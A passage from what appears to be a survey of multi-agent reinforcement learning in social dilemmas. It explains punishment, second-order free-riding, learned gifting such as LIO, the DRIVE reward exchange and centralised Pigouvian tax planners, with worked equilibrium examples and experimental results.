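The falling probability made hardly any difference when the agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little to punish. It mattered against opponents with fixed policies. An agent kept giving up reward to fine a partner that always defected when the probability was fixed at 1, but fined that partner less and less when the probability fell.

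All these figures, like the learning curves for the grid games, are environment returns and leave out the losses from punishment. The omission probably matters little at the end of training but could matter a great deal at the start. For example, in the public goods game with a fine and cost of 0.7, if all five players defect and punish one another, they impose 20 fines and lose 28 points between them, but the environment return is 0. By comparison, a round in which everyone contributes earns the group 10.

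#### Two agents that punish everything

Tang and colleagues also tried an agent that learns norms from public sanctions, like the one Vinitsky and colleagues built. (Tang and colleagues cite Yaman and colleagues for it, but they describe an agent that gets pseudorewards for punishing what the group punishes, which fits the agent Vinitsky and colleagues built.) In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action. They collected pseudoreward instead of coins, and their return was very low.

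The Coin Game is a hard case for such an agent because the group has only two members. Each agent's own punishments make up half the evidence about what the group disapproves of. If one agent punishes the other a little too often, no third agent provides examples of restraint, and the pseudoreward then encourages both to punish more. This is a conjecture, but it fits the bandwagon effect that Vinitsky and colleagues describe.

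### When agents can decline to punish

In adaptive punishment, agents never choose whether to pay for a fine. Tang and colleagues added an optional punishing action to several other methods, including ordinary independent learning. The independent learners didn't learn to use it well, and kept stealing coins and hunting hares.

A small change to the public goods game shows why. Suppose each player now decides whether to be a punisher, who fines every defector 0.7 and loses 0.7 for each fine. One punisher is enough to deter the other four, because a defector gains 0.4 and loses 0.7. A punisher doesn't fine itself, however, so a lone punisher can safely defect. The game has these equilibria if each player treats the others' policies as fixed:

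| Punishers | What the players do | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All defect | 0 each |
| 1 | The punisher defects, the other four contribute | 2.4 for the punisher, 1.4 for each of the others |
| 2 to 5 | All contribute | 2 each |

When two or more players are punishers, nobody defects, so punishers lose nothing and have no reason to stop.

Learning agents make mistakes, though, because they have to try out different actions. Suppose each contributor defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds. A punisher then meets an average of 0.04 defections per round and loses $0.04 \times 0.7 = 0.028$ points by fining them. It would earn slightly more by leaving the fines to others. This is true for every punisher, however many there are, so only the first row of the table is still an equilibrium.

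Cooperation could therefore collapse with little warning. As the number of punishers falls from five to two, contributions stay the same and each player that stops punishing saves 0.028 points per round. When only one punisher is left, it can defect without being fined. Once it stops punishing too, the others can also defect without a fine, and everyone's reward falls to about zero.

An agent that foresaw how the others would adapt would choose differently. If nobody punishes, becoming the first punisher eventually raises its reward from 0 to 2.4, and becoming the second raises it from 1.4 to almost 2. A third punisher would gain nothing. Such agents would therefore settle on exactly two punishers, each of whom would prefer to be one of the three players who don't punish.

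*Foresighted policy gradient reinforcement learning* (2008) noted that a selfish agent can maximise its long-term reward by giving up some reward to punish others, but that most multi-agent learning algorithms of the time did not sustain cooperation in social dilemmas.

Even a patient agent may find that the others learn too slowly. Each defector that starts contributing adds 0.6 points per round to every player's reward. If it changes after one fine, the punisher recovers its 0.7 points within two rounds. Suppose instead that the defector needs $m$ rounds of fines, and then contributes for good. The punisher comes out ahead only if

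$$0.6\,\gamma^m > 0.7\,(1-\gamma^m), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma^m > \frac{0.7}{1.3} \approx 0.54.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the defector has to change within 61 rounds. Agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard took hundreds of episodes to change their behaviour.

One remedy is to make the pool's multiplier depend on how many players punish. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) studies populations in which punishers contribute and pay to fine each defector, and lets the multiplier vary with how common each strategy is. In the five-player example, each player's share of a full pool equals the multiplier. If the multiplier dropped from 3 to 2.97 when a punisher stopped punishing, that player would lose 0.03 points and save 0.028, so they would no longer gain by stopping. However, few real commons are likely to work this way.

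### Direct and third-party punishment

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023; final journal version 2025) lets agents choose whether to punish. Five agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, either the two players can punish each other (direct punishment) or agents that weren't involved decide whether to punish (third-party punishment).

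The punisher loses 10 points, which is more than the 3 its target loses. In most such games, including Harvest, the target loses more. Dasgupta and Musolesi then return part of the punisher's loss if the target had defected, and compare two refund amounts.

| | Punisher's net reward | Target | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a defector, 7 points returned | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, 12 points returned | +2 | −3 | −1 |
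| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |

With 7 points returned, the punisher gives up as much as the defector loses, the same ratio that Tang and colleagues use. No group learned to punish or cooperate at this ratio. With 12 points returned, every group learned to do both.

The agents also had public reputations, which rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. Punishers did not recover the 3 points they gave up to punish, even in groups where agents chose partners by reputation and a punisher could have attracted better ones. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice are not enough to solve second-order free-riding among learning agents. This is strong evidence against using adaptive punishment to model what selfish agents would choose, because agents that can decline to punish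 stop imposing fines that take this much of their own reward.

The rest of their comparison uses the 12-point version, so its agents profit from punishing defectors. Groups with third-party punishment cooperated somewhat more than groups with direct punishment. Groups with both kinds cooperated most and learned to do so fastest, but they always earned the least. Groups with direct punishment and partner choice earned the highest total reward.

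Punishment of cooperators explains most of this reversal. One fine on a cooperator reduces the group's reward as much as 13 fines on defectors. In groups with direct punishment, many agents defected early on and cooperators were often fined, but the widespread defection gave punishers many chances to learn which agents were worth punishing. These groups later punished defectors almost exclusively, and punished less overall than any other groups. Groups with third-party punishment began to cooperate sooner, so they had fewer chances to learn from punishing defectors, and they never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Groups with both kinds of punishment had twice as many chances per game to punish cooperators.

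Practice at punishing mattered in the berry game of Köster and colleagues too.

### Letting the punisher keep the fine

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) removes the punisher's loss in another way. At each step, an agent chooses its own action and names an action to penalise. If its partner takes that action, the partner loses a fixed amount and the agent receives it. The penalty is a transfer, like the sanctions in the model of Yaman and colleagues.

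The agents were independent Q-learners. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with a penalty of 2 points, they learned full cooperation. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, each agent met a random partner at every step, and the two could penalise only each other. More than 90 percent of the agents cooperated, while groups without penalties failed to sustain cooperation.

In a group of 16, agents that could penalise earned more than those that couldn't, whatever the mix of the two. Nobody therefore gains by leaving the penalties to others, so second-order free-riding disappears.

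But the transfer creates a problem, because an agent gains most by penalising whatever its partner is likely to do. With a penalty of 2 points in their Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gains 0.5 points, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If a player cooperated more than half the time, its partner would always penalise cooperation, and the player would do better to defect. If the player cooperated less than half the time, its partner would always penalise defection, and the player would do better to cooperate. Both players therefore cooperate exactly half the time in equilibrium.

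The learners did much better than this equilibrium. Schmid and colleagues suggest that they settled on cooperation because they explored less as training went on. Results from the 64-agent game support this. By the end of training with a penalty of 160 points, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection, about ten cooperated and penalised cooperation, and about four defected and penalised cooperation. With roughly 60 agents cooperating, an agent that penalised cooperation collected about 150 points per step on average, while one that penalised defection collected only about 10. Most agents therefore missed a large reward that further exploration might have revealed. The high rate of cooperation may not last among learners that keep exploring.

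Schmid and colleagues also used penalties far above the threshold. A contributor in the 64-agent game gives up 0.97 points, so a penalty of 1 point would deter defection if every partner penalised it. They tested penalties of 50, 100 and 160 points, and found that the larger ones produced more cooperation.

Tang and colleagues tested a version of this agent, and it did worse than ordinary independent learners in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging. They attribute this to the reward for punishing, which distracted the agents from the task.

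### When cooperators have to pay

In a third arrangement, cooperators cannot choose whether to punish, so they can avoid the loss from punishing only by defecting. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) places 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation earns 1 point and mutual defection 0. A lone defector earns 1.1 and a lone cooperator $-0.1$. In each round, a cooperator has a 20 percent chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours. For each neighbour it punishes, it loses $c$ and the neighbour loses $\delta$.

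If $k$ of an agent's four neighbours cooperate, it earns more in that round by cooperating when

$$\delta k > 2 + c\,(4-k).$$

When all four neighbours cooperate, the cost of punishing drops out and any fine above 0.5 is enough. When none do, no fine helps, and a higher cost makes cooperating even less attractive. Both cooperation and defection can therefore sustain themselves once they are common. (The learners also took later rounds into account, so this one-round condition only roughly predicts what they did.)

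Without punishment, about 47 percent of the agents cooperated. As the fine increased, cooperation rose smoothly if punishers lost little reward by punishing, but changed abruptly if they lost a lot. When they lost 0.4, cooperation died out with a fine of 0.62 but reached a high level with a fine of 0.63.

When fines were weak and punishers lost a lot of reward by imposing them, cooperation fell almost to zero, far below the 47 percent without punishment. Cooperators lost more by punishing than they gained from its effect on defectors, so agents learned not to cooperate.

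The outcome also depended on history. With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, some runs ended in almost full cooperation and others in almost full defection. In the cooperative runs, cooperators first became rare, then formed small clusters that grew and merged. The agents had learned to cooperate when there were at least two cooperators among themselves and their neighbours, and to defect otherwise. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cost step by step and then lowered it again, the same cost could produce different levels of cooperation on the way up and on the way down. A designer who lets the cost rise until cooperation collapses may have to lower it well below that point before cooperation recovers.

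### Fines that cost more than they save

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a much more stable result with language models. In a public goods game with a punishment stage, its agents contributed 94 to 97 percent of their endowment throughout training. Without the punishment stage, contributions peaked at 81 percent and then fell to 31 percent. But the training rewarded these agents for collective results, so the high contributions aren't evidence that selfish agents would give up their own reward to punish others.

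An outside institution could also pay to impose the fines, so that no agent has to. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculate how large such fines should be. In their model, players copy others who earn more, and the institution spends money to lower each defector's payoff. Welfare is the players' total payoff minus this spending, so every fine reduces welfare by the defector's loss plus the institution's spending.

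The best fine is provably either zero or close to the amount a player gains by defecting. When it isn't zero, it gets closer to that amount as players copy success more reliably. A smaller fine wastes money without deterring anyone, while a much larger one makes each remaining defection more expensive and deters few additional players.

In a game where cooperators give up reward to help others, the researchers found that the best fine was often zero. It was typically positive only when the help was worth far more than the reward given up, which they illustrated with a ratio of 25 to 1. Below such ratios, a fine may still increase cooperation, but the group would be better off without it.

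Learning agents, however, may need a fine well above the threshold before they respond. In the public goods game of Tang and colleagues, a fine of 0.2 was twice the threshold and still failed when the cost of punishing was high. A larger fine makes learning to cooperate more reliable but wastes more reward afterwards. If each agent defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds and all four others fine it, the group loses 0.28 points per round when the fine and the cost of imposing it are both 0.7, compared with 0.08 when both are 0.2. Reducing the fine once agents have learned to cooperate could avoid most of the extra loss, as long as the fine stays above the threshold.

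## Gifts, learned incentives and taxes: raising another agent's reward

An agent can also encourage cooperation by rewarding it. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains a player 1 point whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). A fine for defecting or a gift for cooperating therefore makes cooperation the better choice in both cases if it is more than 1 point.

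The fine and the gift in the table are both 1.5 points. The table assumes that each player automatically fines or gives points to the other and that punishers lose nothing. The giver loses what the receiver gains.

| Choices | Neither | Fine of 1.5 | Gift of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0, 4 | 0, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

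Once both players cooperate, nobody pays fines. Gifts continue in every round, but each player gives 1.5 points and receives 1.5, so they cancel out. Both players therefore earn 3 points with either fines or gifts.

The difference appears while the players are still learning. If each cooperates half the time, the pair earns an average of 4 points per round without fines or gifts. Gifts leave this total at 4 because they only move points between the players, while fines reduce it to 2.5. If punishers also give up 1.5 points per fine, the total falls to 1.

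Gifts don't always cancel out, however. In Cleanup, an agent that picks apples might give some of its reward to another agent for staying at the river, and it would have to keep giving for as long as the river needed cleaning. By contrast, once a fine deters everyone, it no longer reduces any agent's reward.

### Why a selfish player would not pay

Suppose the two play only once, and each decides whether to give after seeing what the other did. By then, a gift can't change the other's choice, so it only lowers the giver's reward. A selfish player keeps its 1.5 points, the other player expects this, and both defect. For much the same reason, selfish agents won't give up reward to punish others. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that gifts of this kind add no new equilibria in which players choose without randomising.

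If the first player could make a binding promise to give the second 1.1 points for cooperating, the second would earn more by cooperating than by defecting. The first would then do best to defect, earning $4 - 1.1 = 2.9$ points while the second earned 1.1. Both would earn more than under mutual defection, but the second would earn much less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation.

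### Gifts as ordinary actions

Learning agents play many times, so a gift could pay off later. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with ten independent deep Q-learners in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues. Besides the timeout beam, each agent had a gift beam that split 1 point equally among all agents in range. They compared three ways of funding the gifts:

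- **Zero-sum.** The giver loses the point it gives away.
- **Fixed budget.** Each agent can give away 40 points per episode but can't keep them.
- **Replenishable budget.** Each agent gets 1 point to give away for every two apples it collects.

Groups with either budget went through the same collapse as groups without gifts, from about episode 1,500 to 3,500. Groups with zero-sum gifts had only a small dip and reached their final performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

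Generosity was probably not the main reason. The agents sometimes acted at random during training, and a zero-sum agent lost a point whenever it accidentally gave a gift while others were in range. It could avoid this loss by removing its neighbours with the timeout beam. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents therefore learned to aim accurately before apples became scarce. For most of the period in which the other groups collapsed, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents that could not give gifts, but kept more of their rivals out of play.

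Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams and tested agents saved at different points in training, those trained with zero-sum gifts had become greedy more slowly, though they still became greedy in the end.

In every group, giving eventually fell to almost nothing. The agents with budgets still used the gift action occasionally, but only to wait once their budget was empty. The agents couldn't tell each other apart, so they couldn't repay a generous neighbour or exclude one that never gave.

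In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason why independent learners stop giving. As with fines, the giver loses reward immediately but usually doesn't benefit until later episodes, which a standard algorithm doesn't count.

Temporary gifts can be enough to establish lasting cooperation in a game where cooperation is already an equilibrium. In a Stag Hunt, the risk of hunting alone often leads learners to settle for foraging. In the experiments in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, agents gave gifts to each other early in training, which made hunting less risky. They learned to hunt together and then had no reason to go back to foraging. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting becomes the better choice again as soon as the gifts stop.

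### Learning what to pay for

Yang and colleagues built an agent called LIO that calculates how its gifts change what others learn. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that sees the agent's view of the world and the other agents' actions, and outputs a gift for each of them. If $g_i^j$ is the gift from agent $i$ to agent $j$, then $j$ learns from

$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j^{\text{env}} + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i^j,$$

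its reward from the task plus all the gifts it receives on that step. The gift is a direct effect on $j$'s reward, while the giver benefits only through what $j$ learns from it.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, giving gifts as they go.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its total reward.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own task reward in the second episode, minus a penalty for the gifts it gave in the first.

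Let $\eta_i$ be the parameters of $i$'s incentive function, $\hat\theta_j$ the parameters of $j$'s policy after its update, and $J_i$ the return that $i$ gets from the task in the second episode. Leaving out the penalty, the giver follows the gradient

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \eta_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i} \cdot \frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \hat\theta_j}.$$

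The first factor is how a change in the gifts would have changed $j$'s update, and the second is how that change in $j$'s policy affects $i$'s reward. To calculate the first factor, the giver needs to know how $j$ learns. In the basic version, the giver has access to $j$'s policy parameters. In another version, it estimates them from $j$'s behaviour, but it still has to know what $j$ observes and what rewards $j$ gets.

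Yang and colleagues work this out for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player −1, mutual defection −2, and one-sided defection 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator. Defecting again gains 1 point. If the giver pays $g_C$ for cooperation and $g_D$ for defection, one update changes the receiver's probability of cooperating by

$$k\,(g_C - g_D - 1),$$

where $k$ depends on the learning rate and the discount factor. The giver earns 2 points more when the receiver cooperates than when it defects, so its own updates raise $g_C$ and lower $g_D$. Once the difference exceeds 1, the receiver starts to cooperate more. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game.

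### What the giver pays

The proof leaves out the penalty for giving, which turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose the giver subtracts $\alpha$ points for each point it gives, and the receiver currently cooperates with probability $p$. Raising $g_C$ by a small amount earns the giver $2k$ times that amount per round and costs it $\alpha p$ times that amount, so the gift grows only if

$$2k > \alpha p.$$

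If $k = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.04. If the gift counted in full against the giver ($\alpha = 1$), it would shrink to zero. The calculation includes only the gift's effect through one learning update, although the receiver may go on cooperating long afterwards.

Yang and colleagues found that too large an $\alpha$ drives gifts to zero before the agents can learn what the gifts achieve. They set $\alpha$ to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, where a gift of 2 points counted as a loss of 0.0002. This loss is used to train only the incentive function, not the policy.

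LIO's gifts are not transfers because they don't come out of the giver's own reward, as *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also points out. The LIO experiments show that agents can learn which behaviour to reward, but they are weak evidence that selfish agents would give up their own points to do it.

### Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Escape Room and Cleanup

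In 20 runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2 per round, compared with −4 for mutual defection.

In the Escape Room, an agent that leaves through the door earns 10 points, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 point if it moves while too few agents are at the lever. The best total is $10 - 1 = 9$ with two agents, one of them at the lever, and 8 with three agents, two of them at the lever. LIO agents came close to both totals, while ordinary policy-gradient learners ended with negative totals. Learners that could give reward as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

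In Cleanup, two agents played for 50 steps on a small map, and each could give the other up to 2 points per step. Over five runs on each of two maps, LIO agents collected significantly more apples than ordinary learners or agents averse to being ahead. They came close to a central learner that controlled both agents and maximised their joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned the river, while the other picked almost all the apples and gave points to the cleaner.

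Yang and colleagues also tested the apple picker's incentive function with scripted partners. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes of training, it gave clearly more reward for a shot that cleared waste than for one that missed. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too, perhaps because the picker's partner in training no longer missed and the network had lost the distinction. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier may have failed for a similar reason once offences became rare.

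LIO's success in Cleanup depended on a simplification. The agents couldn't turn, so they couldn't fire at the waste from among the apples and had to walk to the river to clean it. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) allowed turning, and LIO then failed to learn efficient policies on either map.

### Can a giver exploit the receiver?

An agent that can change other agents' rewards can do so for its own benefit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to prevent this, and their experiments contain two examples of it.

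The first comes from pairing a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The LIO agent learned to defect and to pay its partner for cooperating, as in the example of the binding promise. Their joint reward was about −3 per round, better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Before gifts, the LIO agent earned 0 and its partner −3. A gift of just over 1 point would leave the partner slightly better off than under mutual defection (−2) but far worse off than under mutual cooperation (−1).

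This might still count as a fair trade, since the partner gains something compared with mutual defection. The second example is harder to defend. In a one-sided version of the Escape Room, only the LIO agent could use the door, and its partner lost 1 point by moving to the lever but would have earned 0 by staying where it was. The partner learned to pull the lever, and its average reward, including the gifts, was between −1 and 0, while the LIO agent earned close to 10.

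Yang and colleagues explain that the gifts had to exceed the partner's loss only at the start. Once the partner had learned to pull the lever, it explored less and less, so it rarely discovered that staying put had become the better choice. A partner that kept exploring would be more likely to discover when the gifts no longer covered its loss, although it would also make more mistakes.

Exploitation did not appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two LIO agents could both give gifts and had equal power to influence each other. They reached mutual cooperation. LIO agents can't refuse a gift, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a smarter agent might accept only some gifts, depending on how the giver behaves. If the gifts an agent receives no longer cover its losses, refusing them would protect it only if it also stopped doing the work.

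None of these experiments includes a third agent that the other two could harm. In a larger group, one agent could reward another for removing a third from play, and both the giver and the recipient might gain.

### When the size of the rewards changes

A gift of 1.5 points outweighs a gain of 1 point from defecting. If every reward became ten times as large, defecting would gain 10 points and the same gift would be too small. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method that adjusts the payment automatically.

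After each step, an agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward so far in that period of training and sends back the difference. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own reward.

Suppose a defector earns 4 points and sends this number to a cooperator whose average is 0. The cooperator replies with $0 - 4 = -4$. The defector's reward becomes $4 - 4 = 0$ and the cooperator's becomes $0 + 4 = 4$, so the two swap rewards. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1. The swap still works if all the rewards are ten times as large.

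The full swap happens only if the cooperator has been exploited for some time. If two players have nearly always cooperated, the victim's average is close to 3, and its reply to a sudden defection is about $3 - 4 = -1$. The defector then keeps about 3 points, as much as it would have earned by cooperating, so an occasional defection gains almost nothing but isn't punished either.

Between two agents, the exchange transfers reward from one to the other. In larger groups it can increase the total reward, because a defector subtracts only the lowest reply while every neighbour is compensated in full. With three neighbours that each average 0, the defector in the example would lose 4 points and the neighbours would gain a total of 12.

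Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times, first with constant rewards and then with rewards that changed in one of four ways. The rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2 percent of it, increased in steps, or rose and fell in waves that repeatedly brought them close to zero.

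With constant rewards, DRIVE did about as well as MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. DRIVE changed little when rewards grew steadily, shrank or changed in steps. When rewards rose and fell in waves, its cooperation dropped briefly when they were near zero, then recovered. MATE became much less cooperative in every case except Harvest with steadily growing rewards. LIO held up in the four-player Coin Game but did much worse in the other games, even though it learns the size of its gifts.

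DRIVE depends on honest reports. A defector that doesn't send its reward gets no reply, so it keeps its 4 points and leaves the cooperator with 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it gives up the benefits of the exchange, but in their own analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma it keeps the full reward for defecting. A neighbour can also send a false reply and lower the reward of an agent that did nothing wrong. The method therefore suits agents whose designers have all agreed to use it, but it remains unclear why a selfish agent would take part.

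### A tax on the harm to the group

A central authority could change the agents' rewards without relying on their consent. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm others, such as pollution, so that whoever causes the harm has to take it into account. Hua and colleagues apply this idea to learning agents.

Let $Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}^*)$ be the discounted sum of all agents' rewards, now and later, if everyone acts in the best way for the group. Let $Q(s, \mathbf{a}^*_{-i}, a_i)$ be the same sum if agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ instead. Hua and colleagues define the externality of $i$'s action as the gap

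$$E_i = Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}^*) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}^*_{-i}, a_i).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two cooperators earn 6 points in total, and a cooperator and a defector earn 4. The gap is 2, and a tax of 2 points on defecting makes cooperation the better choice. (As printed, the formula for the modified reward adds the gap instead of subtracting it, which would reward harm. The proof treats it as a tax.)

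This definition covers both direct and delayed harm. In the first section's example, a fine and the loss of the last apple each reduce a neighbour's reward by about 50 points, so they add almost the same amount to the gap. A tax equal to the gap would also penalise the offender on the step of the offence, so the offender wouldn't have to trace a later shortage back to the last apple.

The gap includes the agent's own gains and losses, so it doesn't exactly measure the harm to others. The defector in the example lowers its partner's reward by 3 points and raises its own by 1, so the gap is 2. An agent that wasted its own time would also create a gap, even if it harmed nobody. The gap is never negative, because no action can beat the best one for the group, so the definition can't identify behaviour that deserves a subsidy.

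In practice, a central learner called the tax planner takes a share of each agent's reward and redistributes the proceeds. Instead of calculating the gap, it learns how much to take from and give to each agent to maximize their total reward. If two harvesters earn 1 point each and the planner takes 40 percent, it can give 0.8 points to a cleaner that earned nothing. It can also save tax revenue for later. Hua and colleagues prove that the best tax policy has the same qualitative effect as a tax on the gap, but their proof only holds if it ignores how the agents influence each other.

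A tax on rewards can also be much smaller than the harm. In the Escape Room experiments, the planner can take at most an agent's whole reward. With that limit, an agent that ate the last apple in a corner of Harvest would lose at most 1 point to the tax, although its neighbour lost 49.5. That could still deter it, since a full tax would leave it with no gain from the apple.

The planner reached the best totals in the Escape Room and came close to the best total in two-player Cleanup, even when agents could turn. In a larger, five-agent version of Cleanup, it did better than the three methods Hua and colleagues compared it with. In one episode they describe, two agents harvested full-time and paid heavy taxes, one cleaned full-time and received large payments, and two did some of each.

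This system does not rely on voluntary payments, and agents cannot avoid the tax by withholding a report. But the planner must see the whole state of the world and every agent's action and reward, and it must be able to change all of those rewards. Agents that belong to competing companies might not accept such a planner. Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work.
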